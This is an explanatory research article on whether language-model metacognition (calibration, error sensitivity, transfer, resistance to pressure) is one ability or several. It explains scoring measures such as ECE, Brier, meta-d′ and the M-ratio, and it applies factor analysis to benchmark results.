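# Is metacognition in language models one ability or several?

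## What is being asked, and the terms it uses

Metacognition is a system's assessment of its own thinking and its use of that assessment. Psychologists have studied it in people, mostly through confidence ratings and decisions such as whether to keep studying an item. Since about 2023, researchers have also applied the term to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They test whether a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, whether it uses that distinction when deciding what to do, whether its self-knowledge carries over to new tasks, and whether it keeps a correct answer when challenged. They have not settled whether these tests measure several abilities, one ability, or just how capable the model is.

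Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, gave 20 language models 524 questions across six kinds of task. After each answer in five of the tasks, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet that it was right. Google's Gemini 3 Flash earned the highest overall score, but it kept at least 95% of its answers, whether they were right or wrong. In the extreme case, a model answers nine questions in ten correctly, states 100% confidence in all ten and withdraws none. Its users know roughly how often it errs, but its confidence ratings and withdrawals don't help them find the errors. Whether the same model would also give up correct answers under pressure, or misjudge itself in a field where it is weaker, depends on how these abilities are related.

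### Monitoring and control

Most of the vocabulary comes from the psychology of memory. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) splits cognition into two levels. The object-level carries out a task, such as recalling a fact, and the meta-level contains a model of what the object-level is doing. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object-level to the meta-level, which updates that model. Control runs in the other direction, when the meta-level starts, continues or stops an action at the object-level. Koriat (2000) defined the terms more simply, with monitoring as the subjective assessment of one's own knowledge and control as the processes that presumably use that assessment.

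A student revising for an exam goes through this loop many times. She decides how well she needs to know the material, studies an item, judges how well she now knows it, and stops when she thinks she has reached that level. If her judgement is wrong, she stops at the wrong time. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens recount, students were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it perfectly, but they then recalled only 49% of the items. In a language model, monitoring means estimating whether its own answer is, or will be, correct. Control means acting on that estimate, for example by withholding the answer, asking for help or revising.

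Control alone provides no information, so it needs a monitoring component that Nelson and Narens called "logically (even if not always psychologically) independent" of it. The qualification in parentheses matters because two functions can be defined separately and still vary together in every person or machine, and only data can show whether they do.

Nelson and Narens also sketched three arrangements that depart from the normal two-way loop. In one, the upper level controls the lower level but gets no feedback from it. In another, which they called "spylike", the upper level receives information but has no influence. In the last, two parts interact as equals, and neither is a meta-level to the other. Cacioli attributes a slightly different set of three to the 1990 scheme: monitoring without control, control without monitoring, and the two working together. This set includes what the original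 treats as the normal case and omits the arrangement between equals.

Gemini 3 Flash kept every answer, which Cacioli describes as consistent with monitoring without control. This behaviour is also consistent with a lack of monitoring, since a model that could not detect its errors would keep every answer too. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a separate measurement of monitoring, such as confidence ratings or the probabilities the model assigns to its answers.

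In all of this work, researchers infer metacognition from behaviour. Nelson and Narens treated people's reports about their own minds as data to be explained, and compared themselves to someone who studies a telescope to learn where it distorts. The same caution applies when a model outputs that it is 95% sure. Researchers can check that output against the model's record of right and wrong answers without taking a view on what, if anything, lies behind it.

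### Four more terms

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. If a model gives a hundred answers with 80% confidence in each and 80 are right, it is well calibrated on those answers. If only 55 are right, it is overconfident.

Sensitivity is how well confidence separates a model's own right answers from its wrong ones, whatever the overall level of confidence. Suppose a model states 95% on every right answer and 90% on every wrong one. Its sensitivity is perfect, because a user could sort the right answers from the wrong ones by confidence alone. But if half the answers are wrong, its calibration is very poor. A model that gets 70% of its answers right and states 70% every time has perfect calibration but no sensitivity.

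The difference matters in practice because engineers can correct calibration without changing the model. Temperature scaling, a single correction applied to a model's probabilities after training, can bring average confidence into line with accuracy. Because the model itself stays the same, *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) does not count this improvement as a metacognitive change. Authors also use the terms differently. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) use "calibration" to mean sensitivity, the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. Sensitivity depends partly on the model's accuracy, so researchers often report metacognitive efficiency, which is sensitivity relative to what that accuracy would allow.

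Transfer means that self-knowledge shown in one domain or task also guides the model in another. In Cacioli's battery, Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones by 93 percentage points when it compared magnitudes, but by only 8 points on a task about learning invented words. Cacioli asked each model each question once, so part of that difference may be noise. Even so, a buyer who had seen only the magnitude task would have greatly overestimated the model's self-knowledge.

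Resistance to pressure means keeping a correct answer when challenged without good reason, while still yielding to good reasons. If a model answers that the capital of Australia is Canberra and the user insists, with no argument, that it is Sydney, the model should keep its answer. If the user points out a real error in its arithmetic, the model should correct it. A model that never changes its answers would therefore get full marks on a test that contains only bad challenges.

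*MEDLEY-BENCH* (Abtahi, Karbalaie and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this ability. Each model analyses a problem alone, revises its analysis after working through a self-review checklist, and revises again after reading eight analyses by other AI systems and a summary of their consensus. The change at the last step measures social influence separately from the revisions the model makes on its own. Because 100 of the 130 problems have no single right answer by design, the benchmark mostly measures how sensibly a model revises and can seldom show that a model kept a correct answer.

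In Nelson and Narens's scheme, keeping or changing an answer is a form of control. It is less certain that this control draws on monitoring. A model may change its answer when challenged because it estimates that it was probably wrong, or because its training rewarded agreement with users, and its behavior looks the same in both cases.

### Four possible answers

Test results can be arranged in a table with a row for each model and a column for each test: accuracy, calibration, sensitivity, withdrawal of errors, the same measures in a new domain, and resistance to pressure. The models make up the model panel, which is the equivalent of a sample of people in psychology. Each view of metacognition predicts a different pattern in the columns.

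| View | Pattern it predicts |
|---|---|
| Metacognition is general capability | The metacognition scores follow accuracy. Among equally accurate models, only noise separates them. |
| It is one ability, distinct from capability | The metacognition tests rank the models alike, but in a different order from accuracy. |
| It is several independent abilities | After allowance for accuracy, a high score on one metacognition test gives no clue to the others. |
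| It is layered | The metacognition scores tend to rise together, yet each model keeps strengths and weaknesses that the shared part does not explain. |

The shared part in the layered view is a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the shared variation among many test scores. Even if we found one, we would not yet know what it represents. It might be metacognition, capability, or something more ordinary, such as skill at writing articulate answers.

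A single dissociation does not settle whether metacognition is one ability or several. Psychologists use the term for a case where one ability is high or changes while another is low or does not change. Researchers who build benchmarks often present dissociations as evidence of separate abilities. But height and weight are correlated across a population even though some tall people weigh little. Similarly, a model that monitors well and controls badly rules out a perfect link between monitoring and control, but it is compatible with a strong one, and so with the layered view.

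The best-known argument for treating metacognition as a distinct faculty comes from Google DeepMind. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides general intelligence into ten cognitive faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, executive functions and metacognition, as a basis for comparing AI systems with people. It defines metacognition as a system's knowledge of its own cognitive processes and its ability to monitor and control them, and divides it into these three parts. Knowledge includes awareness of one's limitations, monitoring includes confidence calibration and noticing errors, and control includes correcting errors and choosing how to learn. The paper does not list resistance to pressure as a separate ability.

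Burnell and colleagues' list of faculties is a hypothesis. They based it on research on human cognition, not on correlations among models' scores, and they expect the faculties to overlap and build on one another. They note that metacognitive knowledge could count as a special case of world knowledge, and that some researchers classify metacognitive control under executive functions. They plan to give an overall score on each faculty and compare it with the scores of a sample of adults. This plan commits them to more than the list does, because a single metacognition score is informative only if results on the tests behind it correlate to some degree, as they would under either the one-ability view or the layered view.

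When they wrote, there were too few good tests of metacognition to check this. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework together with a public competition on the data-science platform Kaggle to build the missing tests. Cacioli developed one of the battery's six tasks for a Kaggle hackathon that year.

Researchers who have since built benchmarks tend to favour separate abilities. Cacioli, an independent researcher, argues that judging an answer afterwards and deciding beforehand whether to seek help are separable, but concedes that 20 models are too few to establish independence. Abtahi and colleagues argue that larger models get better at evaluating reasoning without getting better at control. They also report one dominant factor in their raw ability scores, which fits the layered view better than full independence.

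Some evidence suggests that metacognitive performance reflects general capability. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Metacognition in LLMs* and found that larger models generally score better on metacognitive measures. They warn that this trend rests on few data points, mostly from very small models or proprietary ones of undisclosed size, and that models trained to reason at length sometimes don't follow it. An association with size would not show that metacognition is just general capability, since a distinct ability could also grow with scale. They knew of no work on whether a single global mechanism governs metacognition across domains.

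Moran and Whiting raise a more awkward possibility, that models may have little self-knowledge to sort into abilities. They found that on factual questions, models largely share one sense of which items are hard and differ mainly in how readily they claim to know the answer. A model could then look sensitive to its own errors merely because it recognises questions that language models in general find hard. The single factor they report describes how far models agree on which questions are hard. The general factor in the layered view instead describes how consistently different tests rank the models, so evidence for one factor does not support the other.

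### Why the answer matters

Several ways of deploying language models already rely on one metacognitive signal, assuming that a model's stated confidence carries information about its ability on the question being asked. Moran and Whiting name three: sending each question to whichever model is most confident, letting a model abstain when its confidence is low, and giving confident models more weight when several answer together. The broader question of whether a good score on one metacognitive test is evidence about untested behaviour depends on which of the four views is right.

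Suppose a hospital is choosing between two models for a clinical assistant, and the only published metacognition score for either model measures sensitivity on general-knowledge questions. Liu and colleagues write that when evidence conflicts or key patient information is missing, such a system may need to answer "I don't know" and pass the case to a clinician. If metacognition is just general capability, the hospital can ignore the score and buy the more accurate model. If it is one distinct ability, the score is a fair guide to the model's other metacognitive skills and may justify choosing the less accurate model. If the abilities are independent, the score doesn't show whether the model will withdraw a doubtful diagnosis, or stand by a sound one when a senior doctor objects, so the hospital has to test both directly on medical cases. Under the layered view, the score helps the hospital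 draw up a shortlist, but it still needs the medical tests before it relies on the model to flag its own errors.

The answer also affects how developers should train models. If all the tests measure one ability, teaching a model to state its confidence accurately should also make it better at withdrawing errors and resisting bad arguments. If they measure several, each will need its own training, and a gain on one benchmark may not reduce the other failures.

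## How each ability is scored, and how task accuracy is separated out

Most metacognition scores are calculated from whether the model answered each question correctly and how confident it was. The confidence can be a percentage the model writes down, the probability it assigned to the words of its answer, or a choice such as keeping or withdrawing the answer. Because these scores use the same right-or-wrong data as accuracy, a score can rise just because the model got more questions right. If several scores in a study do this, they will correlate with one another, and the results will look like evidence for a single metacognitive ability even if all the scores share is accuracy.

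### Scores for calibration

Expected calibration error, or ECE, compares confidence with accuracy in groups of answers. Researchers sort a model's N answers into bins by stated confidence. For each bin k, which holds nₖ answers, they take the gap between the share of right answers, aₖ, and the average confidence, cₖ. Then they average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) · |aₖ − cₖ|

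An ECE of 0 means perfect calibration. The score depends on accuracy even when the model's confidence never changes. A model that states 99% confidence on every question has an ECE of 0.19 if it gets 80% of them right and 0.04 if it gets 95% right.

The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, works on single answers. If pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and oᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then:

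Brier = (1/N) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower is better. An answer with 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. When each group k contains answers with the same stated confidence, and a is the model's overall accuracy, the score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier = Σₖ (nₖ/N)(cₖ − aₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ/N)(aₖ − a)² + a(1 − a)

Statisticians call the parts reliability, resolution and uncertainty, in that order. Reliability is a calibration error with squared gaps. Resolution measures how far accuracy in each confidence group departs from overall accuracy. It lowers the score, because large departures mean that confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Uncertainty depends only on accuracy. It is 0.16 for a model that gets 80% right and 0.05 for one that gets 95% right, so the more accurate model has an advantage that doesn't depend on its confidence.

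### A score for sensitivity

Psychologists call the answer to a question the type-1 decision, and the judgement of whether that answer is right the type-2 decision. The usual score for sensitivity is the area under the type-2 ROC curve (receiver operating characteristic), or AUROC₂. To draw the curve, researchers pick a confidence threshold and find the share of right answers above it and the share of wrong answers above it. They plot one share against the other, then move the threshold and repeat. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

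AUROC₂ = P(confidence if right > confidence if wrong) + ½ · P(the two are equal)

An area of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and an area of 1 means that it separates them perfectly. Lowering every confidence by five points leaves the area unchanged, so the score doesn't depend on whether a model's confidence is generally high or low. It still depends on how well the model performs the task, as *The future of metacognition research* points out for studies of people.

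### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 questions right. Model A's stated confidence is 80% on every question. Model B's is 99% on the questions it gets right and 90% on the ones it gets wrong.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.19 |
| Area under the type-2 ROC curve | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.162 |
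| Reliability (lower is better) | 0 | 0.162 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0 | 0.160 |
| Uncertainty | 0.160 | 0.160 |

Nearly all of B's calibration error comes from its wrong answers. The 80 correct answers at 99% contribute 0.8 × 0.01 and the 20 wrong answers at 90% contribute 0.2 × 0.90, for a total of 0.188. This figure depends on the bins. If 90% and 99% fall into the same bin, its average confidence is 97.2% and its accuracy is 80%, so the error drops to 0.172.

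The two Brier scores are nearly the same. A's score consists entirely of the uncertainty term, because its reliability and resolution terms are both zero. B has terrible reliability, but its excellent resolution almost cancels that out. Someone who saw only the Brier scores would think the models were interchangeable. But a developer with a record of B's past answers could treat 99% as "right" and 90% as "wrong", which would reduce B's Brier score to zero. The same method can't improve A's score, because A reports the same confidence whether it is right or wrong.

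B's perfect sensitivity doesn't guarantee good control either. Suppose B withholds every answer whose confidence falls below some threshold. At a threshold of 95%, it withholds all 20 errors and gives all 80 right answers. At 85% it gives every answer, including the errors, and at 99.5% it gives none. B withholds only its errors if the threshold lies between 90% and 99%. Measures of behaviour therefore depend on both sensitivity and the choice of threshold. One such measure is the withdraw delta, which is the withdrawal rate for wrong answers minus the rate for right ones. B would score 100 points on it at a threshold of 95% and 0 at 85%.

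Gemini 3 Flash, which kept nearly all its answers in the six-task battery, might be like B with a low threshold or like A. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* measures its monitoring separately. Each model answered trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, said whether it knew each answer. The simplest score is raw agreement, the share of questions where the model said "yes" and answered correctly or said "no" and answered incorrectly. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest of three proprietary models, with 90.7%. But it answered 92.7% of the questions correctly, so saying "yes" every time would have given it a score of 92.7%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would also have scored higher that way.

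The study's main score avoids this problem by comparing two rates:

type-2 d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of correctly answered questions on which the model says it knows the answer, and F is the same share for incorrectly answered questions. The function z converts a proportion into a distance on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Gemini 3 Flash now comes last with 0.68, against 0.94 for GPT-5.2 and 0.95 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The published rates imply that Gemini claimed to know the answer on 97% of the questions it got right and 88% of those it got wrong, compared with 84% and 53% for Claude. Gemini's self-reports therefore carry some information about its errors, so a low threshold is plausibly part of the reason it keeps everything. This is only a hint, because the two studies used different tasks and prompts.

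Type-2 d′ corrects for a model's general readiness to say "yes" but not for its task performance. Although Liu and colleagues describe this study as estimating meta-d′, that measure requires a further step.

### Meta-d′ and the M-ratio

That step comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception. Suppose a model reads sentences and labels each one positive or negative. The theory assumes that every sentence gives the model some amount of internal evidence for "positive". The evidence from positive sentences forms one bell curve, the evidence from negative sentences forms another, and the two overlap. Task sensitivity, d′, is the distance between their centres in standard deviations:

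d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of positive sentences that the model labels positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences that it labels positive. With rates of 84% and 16%, d′ is 2.

An ideal observer bases its confidence on the same evidence as its answer, and is more confident the farther that evidence lies from the border between the two answers. How well its confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones therefore depends on d′. For an ideal observer that favours neither answer, the theory gives a type-2 ROC area of 0.66 when d′ is 1 (69% accuracy), 0.80 when d′ is 2 (84%) and 0.90 when d′ is 3 (93%). All three observers use their evidence perfectly, but ranking them by ROC area would reproduce their ranking by accuracy.

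Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings that the model actually gave. A program searches for the value that best reproduces how often each rating goes with right and wrong answers. The M-ratio then compares the two:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

If a model's d′ is 2 but its ROC area is only 0.73, its confidence ratings are roughly what an ideal observer with a d′ of 1.5 would give. Its M-ratio is 1.5 divided by 2, or 0.75, so its confidence conveys less about whether its answers are correct than its evidence would allow. The ratio can also exceed 1 when the confidence is based on information the model didn't use to answer.

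In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) checked how much the choice of score matters. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three tasks with two possible answers: judging whether a sentence was positive, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted from it. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5 on at least 10,000 sentences per task. Their M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, below the ideal value of 1.

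The ROC area and the M-ratio mostly agreed when comparing models on the same task, but they differed across tasks. The M-ratios of GPT-5 and DeepSeek did not differ significantly from task to task, but their ROC areas did, and over all models and tasks the ROC area had a rank correlation of 0.9 with d′. Mistral on the speech-or-writing task had a higher M-ratio than DeepSeek on the sentiment task, but a lower ROC area, in line with its lower d′. Researchers who relied on the ROC area to study transfer could therefore mistake a difference in difficulty between two domains for a failure of self-knowledge.

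Signal detection theory also provides a score for one kind of control. The criterion c is the amount of evidence at which the model switches from one answer to the other:

c = −½ · [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A criterion of zero means that the model favours neither answer. In some prompts, Servajean and Servajean told the models that one of the two answers carried a high risk. GPT-5 then gave that answer less often in every task, with its criterion always more than 0.6 standard deviations from zero. The other two models mostly shifted in the expected direction, though some shifts were small. A model could also give the risky answer less often by switching answers at random, but that would lower d′. In 23 of 27 comparisons between risk conditions, d′ showed no clear change, which suggests that the models mainly changed their answers on borderline sentences. This is evidence that they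 act on uncertainty when choosing an answer, but it doesn't test whether they would withdraw an answer they had already given.

Psychologists have found several weaknesses in the M-ratio. *Measuring metacognitive performance* used simulations and human data to show that it still depends on task performance, although much less than the simple difference between meta-d′ and d′ does. It also found that, with standard numbers of trials, people's M-ratios change a good deal from one test to the next, which weakens any correlation with other tests. *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition* found that the ratio also shifts with how cautiously people respond, as when they have to trade speed for accuracy. Nobody has found a clearly better replacement. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared the M-ratio with a wide range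 of alternatives. Three performed about as well, and each of the others was worse on at least one important property, most often because it depended strongly on task performance.

### Two attempts on language models

In *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a measure for language models that is closely related to the M-ratio. They turned multiple-choice questions from eight datasets into two-option questions, pairing the right answer with each wrong one and presenting each pair in both orders. They computed the model's d′ from its answers. They then fitted a second d′, the value that would explain the model's confidence ratings if accuracy rose with every step up in confidence, and divided it by the first. They tested three models, all now several generations old, and obtained confidence ratings in three ways.

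| How they obtained confidence | LLaMA2-70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model states a number | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| The model lists candidate answers with confidence in each | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Average | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

The models rank in the same order in every row, and Wang and colleagues conclude that better-performing models have stronger metacognition. This would mean that metacognition and capability are distinct but grow together, provided the score excludes task ability. If some task ability remains in the score, the same ranking would appear even if the models had equal metacognition. Three models would also fall into this order by chance one time in six, and the three rows aren't independent confirmations because they cover the same models.

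Whether the score excludes task ability therefore matters a great deal, and there is little evidence that it does. Wang and colleagues showed that GPT-3.5's score hardly changed across the eight datasets, while its calibration error, ROC area and Brier score varied widely. With the repeated-answers method, for example, the score stayed between 0.59 and 0.61. But a score that barely responded to the data would be just as stable. Sampling error should also have spread the scores more widely, unless the eight datasets were far larger than 5,000 questions. Cacioli's early estimates of the M-ratio, described next, used that many questions per model and had a margin of error of about 0.1 on either side. The fitting procedure may therefore account for some of the stability.

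In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) at first found the opposite. The study tested four small open models: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its untuned version Llama-3-8B-Base, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Each model answered 5,000 questions from the TriviaQA dataset and 3,000 from Natural Questions at seven settings of temperature, which controls how random the output is. The four models gave 224,000 answers in total. Cacioli measured confidence by the average log-probability of the words in each answer, so the models didn't have to state it as a number.

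The first version overstated the disagreement between the M-ratio and the ROC area when it reported that they ranked the models in fully inverted order. Mistral had the highest area (0.861) and the lowest M-ratio (0.852), and Gemma had the lowest area and shared the highest M-ratio, but Llama-3-8B-Base, which tied with Gemma on the M-ratio, had the second-highest area. More seriously, the M-ratio has no clear meaning for questions with open answers, because its d′ has to come from a choice between two options, which a trivia question doesn't offer. In place of that d′, Cacioli used a measure of how well the log-probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones. Both halves of the ratio then drew on the same confidence signal, so it is not surprising that three of the four ratios were within 0.05 of 1.

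Cacioli later replaced the M-ratio with a measure from information theory:

meta-I₂ᵣ = I(confidence; correctness) / H(correctness)

H is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right, given only the model's overall accuracy, and I is how much knowing the model's confidence reduces that uncertainty. Model A in the earlier example would score 0 and model B would score 1. The measure corrects for how often a model is right but, unlike the M-ratio, doesn't compare the model with an ideal observer.

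With this measure, the second version reported that the more accurate a model was, the less informative its confidence, with the order of the four models exactly reversed. Four models would fall into exactly reversed order by chance one time in 24, so this is weaker evidence that metacognition is separate from capability than it looked. The reversal was also fragile because two of the models were nearly tied on accuracy. In the first version's figures, Llama-3-8B-Base scored 42.8% and Mistral 42.7%, a difference of about five questions in 5,000.

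In the third version, dated July 2026, Cacioli withdrew the claim because the program that marked answers right or wrong had penalised long ones and so underrated the wordiest model. Such an error lowers a model's accuracy, and can also distort its metacognition score, since it may create a false link between confidence and correctness if longer answers have different average probabilities. With corrected marks, the rank correlation between accuracy and metacognitive information is −0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.00 on Natural Questions. With four models, a correlation of −0.80 or lower would occur by chance one time in six. Human checks found that 18.4% of the answers the new program marks wrong are correct, and that this rate differs between models by a factor of 2.4.

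Some results survived, including the finding that the most informative model's confidence carries about twice as much information as that of the least informative, which is Gemma on both datasets. This difference matters if a system accepts only the half of its answers with the highest confidence. Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA then rises 17 points, from 62.7% to 80.1%, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct's rises 24 points, from 58.4% to 82.8%. Someone choosing between the two by overall accuracy would pick Gemma, even though Llama is more accurate on the answers such a system accepts.

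Changing the temperature also separated accuracy from sensitivity. As Cacioli raised it, all four models became less accurate, but sensitivity, the information in their confidence, barely changed in three of them. Such a result within a single model is hard to explain if accuracy and sensitivity are the same thing. However, a higher temperature only makes the choice of words more random and leaves the model's knowledge intact, so the result does not show what would happen to sensitivity if a model became more capable.

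Wang and colleagues' positive association rests on three models and a score that may not work as intended, and Cacioli has withdrawn the reversal. The two findings therefore can't be given equal weight.

### Allowing for accuracy across a panel

Many benchmarks use open questions or record only a choice to keep or withdraw, so they can't compute an M-ratio. Their authors can still allow for accuracy afterwards, when they compare scores across a panel of models. The partial correlation between two metacognition scores x and y, with accuracy z held constant, is:

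r(xy·z) = [r(xy) − r(xz) · r(yz)] / √[(1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²)]

Suppose that calibration and withdrawal of errors correlate at 0.5 across a panel of models, and that each correlates at 0.7 with accuracy. Their shared link to accuracy would alone produce a correlation of 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7). Controlling for accuracy leaves a partial correlation of only 0.02, so the original correlation is almost entirely due to capability and is little evidence of a single metacognitive ability.

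Correcting for accuracy can also mislead. If a benchmark measures accuracy imprecisely, some of the effect of capability stays in the scores and can be mistaken for metacognition. And if better monitoring helps a model answer correctly, for example by prompting it to check its work, then removing the effect of accuracy also removes some real metacognition. A partial correlation near zero is therefore consistent with the view that metacognition is general capability, but it can't rule out that the two have a common cause.

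Accuracy also has to be separated out when scoring transfer and resistance to pressure. Researchers usually score transfer by computing one of these measures again in a new domain, where accuracy is likely to differ. In Cacioli's corrected results, all four models' confidence was least informative on science and technology questions. For Gemma, the measure fell from 0.275 on popular culture to 0.079 on science and technology. Scoring resistance to pressure requires separate rates for bad and good challenges. Counting only answers that were initially right keeps initial accuracy out of the rate for bad challenges, but more capable models may still have better grounds for their right answers.

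### Scores that agree because of how researchers obtained them

Even after a perfect correction for accuracy, two scores can correlate because researchers obtained them in the same way. Psychologists call this shared-method variance. Suppose a study asks models to write assessments of their own reasoning, and a judge, usually another language model, grades each text for monitoring and for control. If the judge favours fluent writing, models that write fluently will get higher grades for both, and this preference will account for part of the correlation between the grades across the panel.

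Prompts and answer formats have the same effect. In Wang and colleagues' table, GPT-4's score doubles from 0.36 to 0.72 when the method changes, and LLaMA2 outscores GPT-4 when LLaMA2 is measured by agreement among repeated answers and GPT-4 by a stated number. Cacioli cites Dai (2026), who found that on a scale from 0 to 100, more than 78% of the models' confidence ratings fell on three round numbers. Using so few values produces many ties, which pull the ROC area towards 0.5. If a study takes several metacognition scores from the same coarse ratings, the ties will lower all of them together. In the six-task battery, the model makes two choices in a row in the same format, whether to keep an answer and whether to bet on it, so a model that habitually agrees will tend to do both.

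In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait–multimethod matrix, a way to separate traits from methods. Researchers measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, in the same sample, and examine all the correlations. For language models, the traits might be monitoring and control, and the methods might be written self-assessments that a judge grades and forced choices that a program checks against an answer key. The invented correlations below show what to expect in three cases, after allowing for accuracy.

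| Pair of scores | Mostly shared method | One ability | Separate abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and control, same method | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Same ability, different methods | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Monitoring by one method, control by the other | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

A study that uses one method can fill in only the top row, where the values for a shared method and for one ability are almost the same, so its results can't distinguish a general metacognitive ability from a fluent writing style. The other rows can distinguish them. Two measures of the same ability should agree even when the methods differ, and should agree more closely than measures of different abilities that share a method. If they don't agree more closely, but monitoring and control still correlate across methods, the evidence favours one ability. In the layered view, the correlations across methods would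 all be positive, but higher for the same ability than for different ones.

The design needs the same models in every cell. Cacioli's paper on the battery cites agreement with the signal-detection study as early evidence that keep-or-withdraw choices and token probabilities measure the same construct. But none of the battery's 20 models is among the four in the signal-detection study, so nobody can calculate a correlation between the two methods. The comparison rests on general patterns in the results. In one pattern that the two studies had seemed to share, ranking the models by accuracy reversed their ranking by metacognition, but this no longer holds in the signal-detection study.

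## Factor analysis and the general factor in capability benchmarks

Ten tests produce 45 pairwise correlations, too many to interpret one by one. Psychologists developed factor analysis to find out whether a few underlying dimensions, or even one, could account for correlations like these. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on different cognitive tests all correlate positively, a pattern now called the positive manifold. He proposed that one general factor, g, explains it.

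Since 2023 researchers have applied factor analysis to language models' scores on capability benchmarks, and more recently to metacognition scores and confidence judgements. Some of the capability studies cover hundreds of models and use very reliable tests, so they show how much factor analysis can establish with good data. If almost all capability tests rank models similarly, metacognition tests built on similar questions probably will too, and a general factor among the metacognition tests could simply be capability.

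### How factor analysis works

The analysis starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each of k tests. Researchers rescale every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test counts for more because of its scoring scale. They then calculate the correlation between each pair of columns and arrange the results in a k × k matrix, R, with 1s along the diagonal.

Next they look for the weighted sum of the k scores that varies most from model to model. The squared weights have to add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always give more variance. This weighted sum is the first component. Its weights v and its variance λ satisfy the equation

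R · v = λ · v

λ is an eigenvalue of the matrix and v is the matching eigenvector. There are k eigenvalues, one per component, and each later component captures the most remaining variance possible while staying uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Each test contributes a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues add up to k and the first component's share of the variance is λ₁/k. A test's loading is its correlation with the component, which equals √λ times the test's weight.

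The simplest case is one where every pair of tests has the same positive correlation, r. All the tests then play the same role, so each gets the weight 1/√k. The variance of the sum is made up of k variances of 1 and k(k − 1) correlations of r, divided by k:

λ₁ = [k + k(k − 1)r] / k = 1 + (k − 1)r

share of the first component = [1 + (k − 1)r] / k

If four tests all correlate with each other at 0.5, the first principal component has an eigenvalue of 2.5 and explains 62.5% of the variance. The other three components explain 12.5% each, and every test loads at 0.79 on the first component.

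The first component's share of the variance depends on the number of tests as well as on their correlation. At r = 0.5, the share is 75% for two tests and 52.5% for twenty. Four uncorrelated tests still give 25%. When the correlations differ from pair to pair, putting their average into the formula gives the smallest possible share.

A large first component doesn't show that the tests measure one thing. Suppose two of the four tests measure monitoring and two measure control. The invented examples below all have an average correlation of 0.5, but they differ in how strongly the tests split into two groups.

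| | No groups | Some grouping | Strong grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between tests of the same ability | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Correlation between monitoring and control tests | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Eigenvalues | 2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.5, 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 | 2.5, 1.3, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Share of the first component | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Omega hierarchical | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

The first component takes 62.5% in every column. The grouping appears only in the second eigenvalue and in omega hierarchical, a measure explained below.

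Researchers therefore have to decide how many factors to keep. Under the Kaiser rule, they keep factors with eigenvalues above 1, because such a factor accounts for more variance than a single test. This rule would miss the grouping in the middle column, where the second eigenvalue is 0.9. Parallel analysis compares the eigenvalues with those from thousands of random tables of the same size as the real one. Researchers keep a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than 95% of the corresponding random ones.

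Small panels produce large eigenvalues by chance. The thresholds below come from two studies of capability benchmarks. The top row is from *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), and the other rows are from *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

| Models | Tests | First eigenvalue that real data must exceed | As a share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 12 | 1.79 | 15% |
| 22 | 4 | 1.81 | 45% |
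| 19 | 5 | 2.06 | 41% |
| 8 | 4 | 2.44 | 61% |
| 7 | 5 | 2.91 | 58% |

With seven or eight models, a first component that takes more than half the variance can be pure noise.

A component also includes variance that belongs to one test alone, such as measurement error. The common-factor model separates this out. With one general factor g, the score on test j is

zⱼ = λⱼ · g + eⱼ

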